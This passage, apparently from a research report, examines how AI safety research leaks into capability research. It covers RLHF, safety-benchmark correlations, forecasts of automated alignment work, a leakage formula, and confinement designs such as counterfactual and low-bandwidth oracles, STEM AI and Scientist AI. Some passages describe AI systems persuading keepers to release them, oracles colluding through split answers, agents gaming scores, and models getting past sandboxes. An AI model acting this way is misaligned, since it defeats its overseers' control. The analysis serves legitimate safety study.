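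### How an alignment method made chatbots useful

The best-known case of safety research contributing to capability research is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which alignment researchers developed to make models follow people's intentions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied it to its language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model would score highly.

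The contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models were the same size, they preferred the retrained one 85% of the time. The final training run for the large version took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at the time, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers set. Alignment researchers had found a cheap way to improve the company's product. OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, which by one estimate had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in late 2022.

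The researchers had also worked to limit the alignment tax, which is the performance a model loses when it is aligned. The new training made GPT-3 worse at some standard tests, but mixing in some of its original training recovered most of the loss. A method that improves the product has a negative tax, and companies will adopt it whether or not they care about safety. Safety methods that are easier to adopt are therefore more likely to spread beyond safety research.

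A safety-only rule would have allowed all of this work, since an alignment team did it for an alignment purpose. To prevent the leak, the rule would also have had to keep the results from the people who built products.

People disagree about how much RLHF sped up AI. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI, defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that safety researchers are few and are not trying to speed up AI, so they should account for only a small part of the progress in capabilities. He thought that others would have developed the method before long, and that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well. He also argued that holding back useful methods lets people underestimate AI for longer, which makes later progress more abrupt.

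A commenter replied that ChatGPT alone had done as much for capability research as about $10 billion of extra investment, and that most of its success came from RLHF. Christiano first found the figure implausible, but accepted it once the commenter explained that total investment in AI was perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano guessed that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. The commenter thought the effect was larger, because the new money would go more directly into building AGI than most AI spending does.

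Comparing two models that OpenAI had released might have settled how much of this was due to RLHF. The first learned by imitating highly rated answers, and its successor was trained by reinforcement learning. Christiano considered the successor only modestly better, while a commenter who had tried both the older model and ChatGPT found ChatGPT much better at dialogue. The models may have differed in their original training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training method.

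If Christiano is roughly right, a few weeks was a small loss in exchange for a method that much later alignment work depends on. But his estimate may be a poor guide to how later safety research will affect capabilities, because where AI agents already run many of the experiments, a useful finding from the safety team could reach the next training run much sooner than RLHF reached customers.

### What safety benchmarks measure

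A company could reduce leakage by choosing safety problems whose solutions do little for capabilities, if it can identify them. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how closely safety and capability are related. They took 26 chat models' results on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score.

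Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability score and by their results on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The researchers treated any correlation below 40% as low.

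| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday ethical norms | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Expressing the right degree of confidence | 20.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) written by people | −31.4% |
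| Not repeating the user's opinion to please them | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge that helps with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. A company could improve its results on these by training a larger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They found that arguments about what a benchmark should measure were a poor guide to what it did measure. For example, one common test of whether a model's confidence is justified had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because it also gives credit for correct answers. A closely related test without this credit had a correlation of only 20.1%.

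Ren and colleagues also describe "safety by association", in which people count work as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher did it. This is a problem for any company that enforces a role restriction by giving only its safety team access to the model. The team could do capability research without breaking the rule.

These correlations show that more capable models usually do better on a given safety test, but not that research aimed at the test makes models more capable, so they do not measure leakage directly. They are more useful for deciding what the safety team should work on. If a problem shrinks as models improve, developers will probably solve much of it anyway, but flattery and dangerous knowledge got worse with scale in these models. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and a company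 could ask for the same figure before assigning AI labour to a project.

Newer models show a less regular pattern. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, using two tests of knowledge to measure capability. On a scale from −1 to +1, capability had a correlation of +0.60 with success at practical tasks and −0.44 with refraining from blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When the researchers expanded the comparison to 40 models, the correlation with refraining from blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16, and the correlation with resisting jailbreaks rose from +0.08 to +0.34. Both changes could be due to chance.

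Wang and colleagues also found that models from different developers differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar. This suggests that safety depends partly on choices developers can make without changing how capable their models are, though the study included only a few models from each developer. Such correlations can also be unstable. In the same study, two safety tests appeared to trade off strongly among seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but the pattern disappeared among 18 (+0.02).

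One of the two knowledge tests was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its creators hoped it would help researchers study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and Ren and colleagues counted it as a safety benchmark. Two years later, Wang and colleagues used it to measure capability. A benchmark made for safety research can become a target for capability research without any change to its questions.

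### An assistant that could do either kind of research

Leike warned that a system very similar to his alignment assistant might mainly speed up capability research, because the daily work of alignment and capability research is so alike. He wrote that by the time an assistant could contribute much to alignment, AI might already be automating machine-learning research in general.

He replied that this would probably happen anyway, since the main obstacle was how capable the models were. If so, working on the assistant would not change the overall pace of AI progress. His prediction has largely proved correct, because the leading companies now use the same models for both kinds of research. But this is only a defense of building the assistant. Once it exists, safety research advances relative to capability research only if it benefits more from the assistant.

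Jan Wehner (2026), in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, tried to forecast which side will gain first. Wehner looked at five areas of safety research and five of capability research, and asked in which order AI would make them ten times as fast as today. He scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with high scores meaning that AI could speed it up more easily. The final scores combined his own judgement with ratings by three AI models. The table gives the average for each side:

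| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success is easy to recognise | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Progress depends more on labour than on computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| The work is more engineering than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Tasks are short | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies have an incentive to automate it | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Scheming AI systems are unlikely to sabotage it | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
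| Plenty of training data exists | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

On these scores, AI will speed up most capability research first. The main exception is the search for better pretraining algorithms, which scored 5.37 because it needs so much computing power. Interpretability (the study of models' internal workings), AI control (ways to use a model safely even if it is misaligned) and tests for dangerous capabilities all scored higher. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04.

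Wehner acknowledges that the forecast depends on rough judgements. He spent about a week on it and is quite unsure of the weights. The two most heavily weighted factors nearly cancel out, since capability research has clearer measures of success but is more often short of computing power. Doubling the weight on the shortage of computing power would shrink the gap between the two averages from 1.24 to about 0.15, bringing the forecast close to Greenblatt's view that AI labour helps safety research more. Capability research would still be ahead if the factor for whether AI systems scheme were removed.

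One reader objected that capability research may need as much creativity as safety research, since the biggest advances came from new ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Wehner agreed that his forecast would be much less relevant if AGI required a new approach. Another reader pointed out that once AI systems can do week-long tasks, measuring improvements in their abilities will take a long time, while many safety questions will still allow quick tests. Clear measures of success might then become less of an advantage for capability research.

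The two Anthropic studies, in which agents improved scores on alignment problems, show that people can make some safety work easier to automate by building good measures first. Wehner recommends building such measures for more safety problems and writing detailed research proposals that AI agents can carry out. He also wants safety researchers to build their own tools for automated research. He accepts a significant risk that such tools will also speed up capability research, but he expects safety to gain much more. However, automation may favour capabilities even if agents remain poor at open-ended research, because faster AI development may not require that skill, as Kirgis and colleagues point out.

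Wehner proposes that companies give safety researchers access to new AI abilities before others get them, an approach called differential access. For example, a company might use a new model only for safety research for one month before using it to improve capabilities. He would also like companies to promise a fixed percentage of their computing power to automated safety research. In this report's terms, the one-month period is a safety-first rule with a time limit, and the fixed percentage is a reserved share.

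Giving safety researchers a month's priority on a new model is more useful if the model greatly speeds up their work. By Wehner's own forecast, the large gains for safety research will come later than those for capability research, so the first models under such a rule would help safety research least. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic study of how fast to develop AI, cites an estimate that AI will take about 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming the top experts at almost everything. One month would be a small part of that period, although a company that introduced several models could give safety researchers a month's priority on each. During each month of priority, the pretraining team could keep using the previous model.

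### Alignment methods in the hands of people who mean harm

An AI system that reliably does what its operators want is dangerous if they want to do harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, therefore argue that alignment research may reduce the risk of catastrophe from misalignment while increasing the risk from misuse. For example, a group that wants to use AGI to take over a country cannot count on a misaligned system to carry out a long plan. Alignment methods could make the system reliable enough to do it.

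The risk varies with the method and with who can use it. RLHF trains models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make them better at supplying dangerous information, while harmlessness works against that. But users can often get round the harmlessness with jailbreaks, and anyone who can train the model further can remove it cheaply. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity to make it more honest or less inclined to seek power, but developers can use the same technique to make it more dishonest. Even corrigibility has this drawback, because people who can correct a system can also redirect it towards harm.

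Safety work other than alignment need not increase misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour research on robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when people try to manipulate it, as well as AI control and good governance. They also think reducing competition between developers would lower the risks of both misalignment and misuse. They call their conclusions speculative and consider only a few methods. Their main argument concerns AI far more capable than people, so it is weaker evidence of how much harm better alignment methods would do in early systems.

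Alignment methods for existing models can also be used for censorship. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) describes three stages at which a company or government can use these methods to control information. Removing facts from the training data has the deepest effect but requires the most money and skill. Training a finished model to refuse certain subjects is cheaper, but further training can undo it. Hidden instructions and filters on a running model are the easiest to change and have the most superficial effect.

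China reportedly uses methods from all three stages. Developers there remove politically sensitive material from training data, and the internet regulator requires them to test their models with 20,000 to 70,000 questions. They must also keep a list of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model has to refuse. About half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The effects extend to some Western models, which give censored answers to prompts in simplified Chinese, probably because of the text they were trained on.

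These cases show that governments already use alignment methods in this way, but not how much each advance in alignment research adds to what governments could already do, since they censored the internet long before such methods existed. Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, but ask researchers to consider how others might misuse their work. They also call for competition between models, better audits and public education.

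Restricting AI systems to safety research offers little protection here, because the safety team's job is to develop better ways of controlling AI systems. The company could give more of its AI labour to robustness and monitoring, or choose not to publish the methods that are easiest to misuse, but outsiders could not then check those methods.

### How much leakage a restriction can tolerate

The share of AI labour that safety research needs depends partly on how much of that research also advances capabilities. Suppose that making a dangerous system safe takes *S* units of labour, and that building it takes *C* units of capability research. A company gives a share *s* of its AI labour to safety and the rest to capabilities, and a fraction *d* of the safety labour also advances capabilities.

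After the company has used *L* units of labour in total, it has done *sL* units of safety work. Its capability research has advanced by (1 − *s*)*L* units directly and by a further *dsL* units through leakage. Safety work finishes when *sL* reaches *S*, and the dangerous system arrives when the two kinds of capability progress add up to *C*. Safety therefore finishes first if

*s* > *S* / (*C* + *S*(1 − *d*))

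If safety takes 3 units and the dangerous system is 6 units away, safety needs more than a third of the labour when nothing leaks. When half of the safety work leaks, it needs more than 40%. At exactly 40%, the company will have used 7.5 units when both sides finish. Safety will have had its 3 units, and capabilities will have had 4.5 units directly and 1.5 through leakage. The table shows the share that safety must exceed in other cases, with the dangerous system always 6 units away:

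| Labour needed for safety | No leakage | A quarter leaks | Half leaks | Three quarters leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 33% | 36% | 40% | 44% |
| 6 units | 50% | 57% | 67% | 80% |
| 12 units | 67% | 80% | 100% | Impossible |

If making AI safe is a small job compared with building the dangerous system, reserving a share of AI use for safety research may be enough even if much of that work leaks. If the job is twice as large as building the system and half of the work leaks, the threshold is 100%, so even a company that uses its AI only for safety research can only tie. In general, exclusive use succeeds only if the leaked work, *dS*, is less than the work needed to build the dangerous system, *C*. Otherwise, leaks from the safety work will have produced that system by the time the safety work is finished. Choosing projects that leak less could then succeed where a stricter rule could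 not. In the 12-unit case, reducing leakage from a half to a quarter would make any share above 80% enough.

Companies may now be far below these thresholds. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), another economic model, assumes that a developer normally puts 50% of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety research, with the rest serving customers. If AI research labour is divided in the same proportion, safety research gets about 9% of it. Even without leakage, safety research would then finish first only if it needed less than a tenth of the labour still needed to build the dangerous system. But these percentages are assumptions, and safety research's share of the labour may be larger than its share of the computing power.

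The calculation treats safety as a job of known size, but nobody knows how large *S* is or can be sure when the work is done. More capable models may do better safety research, which would favour some capability work early on, but they may also be harder to make safe. The calculation also assumes that doubling the labour doubles progress. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a developer has to quadruple the computing power for capability research to double its pace. If that is right, cutting capability research to a quarter of its resources would only halve its speed, and moving labour to safety would gain less time than the formula implies.

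The most important omission is rivals. Suppose a second company has as much AI labour as the first and spends all of it on capabilities. If the first company works only on safety and nothing leaks, each will have used 6 units of labour when the rival builds the dangerous system. That is enough to finish a safety job of 5 units, but not one of 12. If half of the safety work also helps the rival, for instance through published papers, the rival needs only 4 units of its own, and the first company won't finish even the 5-unit job in time. Even if it does finish in time, the rival still has to adopt its methods.

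## Confining a system by limiting what it can see, say and do

A company that wants an AI system to do only safety research could try to prevent it from doing anything else. It could disconnect the system from the internet, show it only the material it needs for one safety problem, and accept only answers to questions from it. Most of the literature on this kind of confinement, known as boxing, is about whether people could hold a machine far more intelligent than themselves. Restricting a system's role also requires a box that lets out safety research but not capability research.

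### From sealed worlds to oracles

*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) addresses a problem that the philosopher David Chalmers presented in 2010. Chalmers imagined developing AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak out. People would observe the systems and give them access to the real world only if they proved benign. He concluded that a perfect seal is impossible, or at least pointless, because a system is useful only if it affects people, and information leaves the simulation as soon as anyone looks at it. A system much more intelligent than its keepers could use that information to persuade them to release it.

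Designers would therefore also have to stop information from leaking in, since a system that has read human writing can learn how people think. Today's language models don't meet this condition because they are trained on vast amounts of such writing. But Chalmers thought confinement was more likely to work with early systems, which people could observe for a while before relaxing the barriers in stages. A role restriction would apply to these early systems.

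Yampolskiy proposed a protocol for more secure confinement, which might delay the harm from superintelligence while people benefited from it. Letting a system answer only yes or no makes it harder for the system to manipulate people. He also thought people should never release a confined AI.

An AI that can affect the world only by answering questions is called an oracle. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed ways of controlling one in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and found that even this narrow design is difficult to control. The main difficulty is that people act on the answers. In informal role-plays, people playing the AI got their supervisors to let them out surprisingly often.

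Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes capability control, which limits what a system can do, from motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, list his methods. The table applies six of them to a safety-only rule:

| Method | Type | Possible use in a safety-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing: limit what the system can sense and do | Capability | Let it study existing models but not touch the next training run |
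| Incentives: make it depend on rewards that people control | Capability | Reward it only for safety results |
| Stunting: give it poorer hardware or data | Capability | Withhold records of the company's best training methods |
| Tripwires: shut it down automatically at signs of danger | Capability | Stop it if it opens the pretraining team's files |
| Direct specification: program in ethical principles | Motivation | Include a rule against capability research |
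| Domesticity: teach it to stay within certain limits | Motivation | Teach it to refuse work outside safety |

Boxing is attractive because it might work even if the system has bad motives. Methods that shape motives depend on developers already being able to align the system, which is the problem they want its help with. But a tighter box makes the system less useful, and in the extreme case there would be no reason to build it.

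### An oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make deliberately pessimistic assumptions: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and release would earn it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would always give that answer. They propose two designs, one that removes the oracle's incentive to give it and one that removes the opportunity.

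The design that removes the motive is the counterfactual oracle, which works as follows:

1. People ask about something that a computer will be able to measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle answers, and with some small probability the system hides the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
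4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by trying to influence readers. It does best by giving the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it.

The reward also has to make honest forecasts the best ones. Suppose that the true value is *F*, the oracle's answer is *o*, and the score after an erasure is −(*F* − *o*)². The average score is then

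−(variance of *F*) − (average of *F* − *o*)²

The oracle cannot change the variance, so it scores best by setting *o* to its predicted average. If it predicts that a model is equally likely to fail 40 or 60 of 1,000 honesty tests, an answer of 50 scores −100 either way, while an answer of 40 scores 0 or −400, averaging −200. If erasures happen only 1% of the time, every expected reward is a hundred times smaller, but the best answer is still 50.

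Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast figure. If a company would have made 6 without a forecast, publishing a forecast of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of published forecasts would do best to predict 10.5, because publishing that forecast would make the profit 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6, the profit without a published forecast, so its error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecast but not when people did.

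A safety team could use such an oracle to predict the results of experiments. The team might ask how often a model will lie after a certain change to its training, then use its computing power to test the most promising changes. But the team would still have to run the experiment when the forecast is erased unread, because otherwise there would be no result to score the forecast against. The team also could not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

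The oracle learns only from erased answers, so training it takes many questions. With an erasure rate of 1%, a team would have to ask 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that avoids this problem. Erasures happen only in the model of the world that the system uses for planning, so people could read every real answer. The variant requires a system whose planning model developers can specify in this way, and today's language models don't work like that.

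The counterfactual oracle is much less useful for producing new ideas. Suppose the team asks for a way to make future models accept being shut down. After an erasure, no person may read the proposal, and no program can tell whether it would work. The team could instead ask for training code, then have a computer run it and score the resulting model on benchmarks. But the code would then affect the company's machines even when nobody read it. The design is safe only if the oracle cannot manipulate the scoring system. In Anthropic's April 2026 trial, agents repeatedly found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem.

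### An oracle that chooses from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can only give answers from a fixed list that people have already judged safe. Its reward can depend on what happens after people read the answer, because no answer on the list would lead to the oracle's release.

A choice among *n* answers carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among 1,024 options at most ten. Designers who want to allow more general answers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

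The reward has to depend only on the current answer. If the oracle also gained from later answers, it could give several that were each harmless but dangerous in combination. Several oracles could do the same. Suppose designers consider any message of up to five bits safe and want to choose among 1,024 options. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If nobody can check the first half before seeing the second, the two oracles could together deliver a ten-bit message that nobody has judged safe. People therefore have to check and reward each answer before asking for the next.

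This oracle can help with questions that no computer could score. For decisions about research funding, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's pick and a randomly chosen project, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its pick turned out. Experienced alignment researchers could judge this, since the comparison can be entirely subjective. They would have to watch for self-fulfilling answers, because a team that expects a project to succeed may work harder on it.

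A safety team could write 1,024 project proposals and ask the oracle which is the most promising. If the team spent three months judging each chosen project before asking again, it would get four 10-bit answers a year, or 40 bits. A research paper of 5,000 words holds about 25,000 bits, at a rough estimate of one bit per letter, which allows for how predictable English is. The oracle could therefore help choose a research programme but could not write up its results.

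Waiting for each answer also gives up the advantage of running many copies at once. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, however, Drexler (2019) pictures advanced AI as a collection of services that perform tasks. He argues that people can readily prevent collusion among superintelligent oracles because it is fragile. If he is right, a team could ask many oracles at the same time, though it would have better grounds for trusting differently trained systems than copies of one model.

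Neither design restricts the oracle to safety research. The pretraining team could ask which of 1,024 training methods will work best, and that ten-bit answer might be very valuable. An oracle that both the pretraining and safety teams could use might even help capability research more, since success there is usually easier to measure, as Wehner's comparison of the two fields suggests. The company would still need a rule about who may ask questions and on what subjects.

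### What the halting problem rules out

A company might let a system propose any action, rather than limit it to a few safe answers, and have a program block the harmful ones. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no such program can work in every case. Their proof starts from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will eventually finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and every input.

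No harm checker can always tell whether running a program would harm people, because such a checker could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any isolated program *T*, someone could write a new program that first runs *T* and then does something harmful. The new program would cause harm if and only if *T* finishes, so by reporting whether it is harmful, a perfect checker would also reveal whether *T* finishes.

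Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that "total containment" is impossible in principle. They add that approximate solutions may be possible if people accept an error rate, which could be arbitrarily small but never zero.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, points out that the proof concerns a procedure that works for every possible program, while engineers only need to know about the program they have built. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Developers could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. CSER accepts that a particular AI system may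 still be too complex to predict in practice.

Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard such problems are, but the example now also supports this reply. A busy beaver is the machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all simple computing machines with the same number of internal states. No procedure can identify busy beavers in general, and in 2021 mathematicians had not settled the five-state case, where about 40 machines remained in doubt. In 2024 an online collaboration settled it by proving that no five-state machine that eventually stops runs for more than 47,176,870 steps, although the general problem remains unsolvable.

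In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose building safety into the design. Developers would construct AI systems only from a finite set of operations that they had already proved to be aligned, and would require every system to finish within a finite time. They would not need to inspect an arbitrary AI afterwards, because the way each system was constructed would prove that it was aligned.

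Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this allows checking only one finite system at a time, and that even that check could take an impractical amount of computing. If the system can rewrite itself, no general procedure can tell in advance whether a safety property will survive the next change. He concludes that automatic certification can last only for systems whose behavior no longer changes. A more capable AI supervisor wouldn't solve the problem, because it would need certifying too.

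A company can avoid part of this difficulty by using a safety assistant that does not alter itself and checking each new version separately. But in Leike's plan the assistant helps to align its successor, so a proof about the assistant would not cover the system it helps to build.

The impossibility proof also matters less if a company is willing to block some harmless actions. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if the control method stops harmful actions and allows all others. A checker that rejects everything it cannot prove safe need not solve the halting problem, though it will block some good research. The low-bandwidth oracle is an extreme case, since it allows only what is on a short list.

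Most alignment work faces an earlier obstacle, which Yudkowsky raised with Omohundro. The proof assumes that people can state exactly what counts as harm, and nobody has defined safety that precisely for an AI model.

### STEM AI: confinement by subject

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger surveyed 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. Under one of them, STEM AI, developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and examine its internal workings to make sure that it was not reasoning about anything else. The aim, in Chalmers's terms, is to stop information about humanity from leaking in, because the model would need a detailed understanding of people to manipulate them.

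A system that knew nothing about people could help with mathematical safety work but would struggle with most other safety work. Alignment researchers study what people want, how models deceive them and where human supervisors make mistakes. The models they study have also learned from human writing. Such a system could not tell whether a chatbot's answer was flattering or misleading.

STEM AI could also do capability research. Finding a more efficient way to train neural networks is a problem in mathematics and engineering, so an assistant could work on it without knowing anything about people. Limiting a system to scientific subjects might make it less manipulative, but restricting it to safety research would require a much finer division, between safety and capability research.

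Drexler argues that a system can keep to a narrow task even if its knowledge is broad. A machine translation system, for example, can benefit from extensive knowledge of the world, but its job is still to translate. A safety assistant could likewise know a great deal about people and use that knowledge only to study models. This approach suits alignment research better than STEM AI does, but designers would have to control the assistant's task rather than rely on its ignorance.

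### Scientist AI: intelligence without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI. They argue that an AI is a dangerous agent only if it combines intelligence, goals and affordances (the means to act on the world). Scientist AI would be intelligent, but its designers would give it no goals and only very limited means of acting.

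The system would explain what it observes without trying to change it. One part would produce theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions, with an estimate of how uncertain each answer is. People could ask for the reasons behind an answer, then for the reasons behind those. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the system to help with scientific research, including AI safety research, and to judge whether an action proposed by another AI is too risky. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

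A safety team could use Scientist AI for some of the conceptual work that an oracle limited to a short list of answers could not do. The team might ask which explanations fit a model's strange behaviour, how probable each one is and what experiment would distinguish between them. If the system had no aims of its own, it would have no reason to slant its answers, but people would still have to check them for mistakes.

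It is uncertain whether a system can be very good at research without pursuing goals. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge several subtle ways their system might start to behave like an agent, but they think its design can prevent this. Soares, as described earlier, would expect the habit of working around obstacles to come with the ability to do important research.

Scientist AI's lack of goals also doesn't limit what people do with its answers. The pretraining team could ask it for the best explanation of a failed training run, and the answer might help them make the next model more capable. A person or a simple program could also repeatedly ask it what to do next and carry out each suggestion, which would give the combined system both a goal and a way to act. The company would have to prevent such uses by other means.

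### Code, computing power and data

Oracles and Scientist AI leave the experiments to people, but much of the value of AI labour comes from having the system run them. The table shows what people would still have to do as a company relaxed the box:

| What the system may do | Safety work it could do | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Choose from a list | Pick a promising project | Write the proposals and carry out the project |
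| Forecast measurements | Predict which training change will reduce lying | Design and run the experiments |
| Write text | Propose explanations and criticise a safety assessment | Judge the arguments and test them |
| Write code but not run it | Prepare an experiment and the analysis of its results | Review the code, start the runs and fix failures |
| Run code on isolated computers | Carry out experiments on existing models | Choose the problems and check the results |

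If people must still do 20% of the work because the system is boxed, AI labour can make the team at most five times as productive, however many copies the company runs. An oracle, which only answers questions, could not have done any of the engineering that the agents did for Kirgis and colleagues.

Leike has suggested that an alignment assistant could do without the internet. If so, the company could limit the assistant's contact with the world and still let it do research. The company could copy published papers, existing models and test data onto isolated computers, let the assistant work freely there, and have people inspect the results before taking them out. Sandboxes can have faults, and AI models have sometimes got past them in tests, so the company would also have to keep checking that the isolation worked.

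But capability research also needs code, computing power and data. An assistant that can train a small model to be more honest can also train one to learn faster, and running it on isolated computers does not prevent that. The company could withhold the pretraining team's code and data, though the assistant could still draw on many published methods.

Limiting the computing power for training may be more effective, because capability research depends more heavily on large experiments than safety research does. The company could provide enough chips to run many copies of the assistant but allow each copy to train only small models. That would have been enough for the main part of Anthropic's August trial, but not for testing the repair methods on a production model. A strict limit would therefore also prevent the assistant from checking whether a repair works on the model the company plans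 to release.

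## Training a model that can do only one job

Instead of confining a system that could do capability research, a company could try to build one that can't. The model would know how to look for deception in other models but not how to plan a better training run, so it would matter much less who used it. Developers have five main ways to attempt this:

- Narrow training: train a new model only on material for the job.
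- Pruning: take a general model and delete the parts that the job doesn't need.
- Scoping: train a general model to refuse everything outside the job.
- Data filtering: remove the unwanted subject from the original training data.
- Unlearning: make a finished model lose knowledge it already has.

Pruning, scoping and unlearning all start from a general model, which the company still has afterwards. Unless the company deletes that model or blocks access to it, the pretraining team can keep using it. In that case, narrowing the helper would make it safer but would not slow capability research.

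### Narrow data and the skills beneath a skill

The obvious way to build a specialist is to train it only on its speciality. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested this with an artificial puzzle. Each example contained a row of 64 ones and zeros. In each of four easy tasks, a small neural network had to say whether a different set of four positions held an odd or even number of ones, and it had to learn from the examples which positions mattered. The hard task was to do the same for all 16 positions together.

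The researchers trained 40 networks on all five tasks, and 27 of them learned the hard one within two billion examples. They trained another 40 on the hard task alone, and none learned it. A network that can already do the easy tasks probably only has to combine four answers, while one that sees only the hard task has to find all 16 positions at once.

Alignment research also depends on simpler skills. A model has to read English, write code and follow a statistical argument before it can judge an experiment on deception. If a developer trained it only on alignment papers, it would probably learn none of these well, and adding the missing material would produce something close to a general model. The puzzle may exaggerate the problem. Michaud and colleagues call it fairly contrived, and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad collection of text. But a research assistant,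 unlike a driving system, has to read papers and write programs.

### Cutting a general model down

If broad training is necessary, developers could train the model broadly and then remove the skills it doesn't need. To prune a network, they switch off each neuron in turn, measure how much this affects the task they want to keep, and delete the neurons that matter least. Removing unneeded skills this way would be easy if each skill had its own neurons.

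In the puzzle networks, skills often shared neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of tasks, then deleted as many neurons as they could while preserving the ability to do one family's hard task. They could often still recover some of the ability to do the other family's hard task. When they first trained the network further on the wanted task, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero, they could not recover the unwanted task, however many neurons they kept.

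They also pruned Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, to specialise it in predicting Python code. For a given size and amount of data, this worked better than training a new model from scratch or training one to copy a larger model's predictions. But once the model had trained on Python a little longer, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least important, so their method for finding important neurons had not identified a separate set for Python. They also did not test what else the pruned language models could do, so the experiment does not show how to make a model bad at everything except Python.

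Michaud and colleagues think the prospects for training narrow models depend on why today's models are so general. If a model has learned many separate skills, developers should be able to extract the ones they want, but if its abilities come from a single general method for solving problems, a narrow model as strong as a general one may be hard to build. Yudkowsky assumes something like the second possibility in his example of a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. The shared neurons are weak evidence for his view, since the penalty did separate the skills in the puzzle networks.

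### Teaching a model to refuse other work

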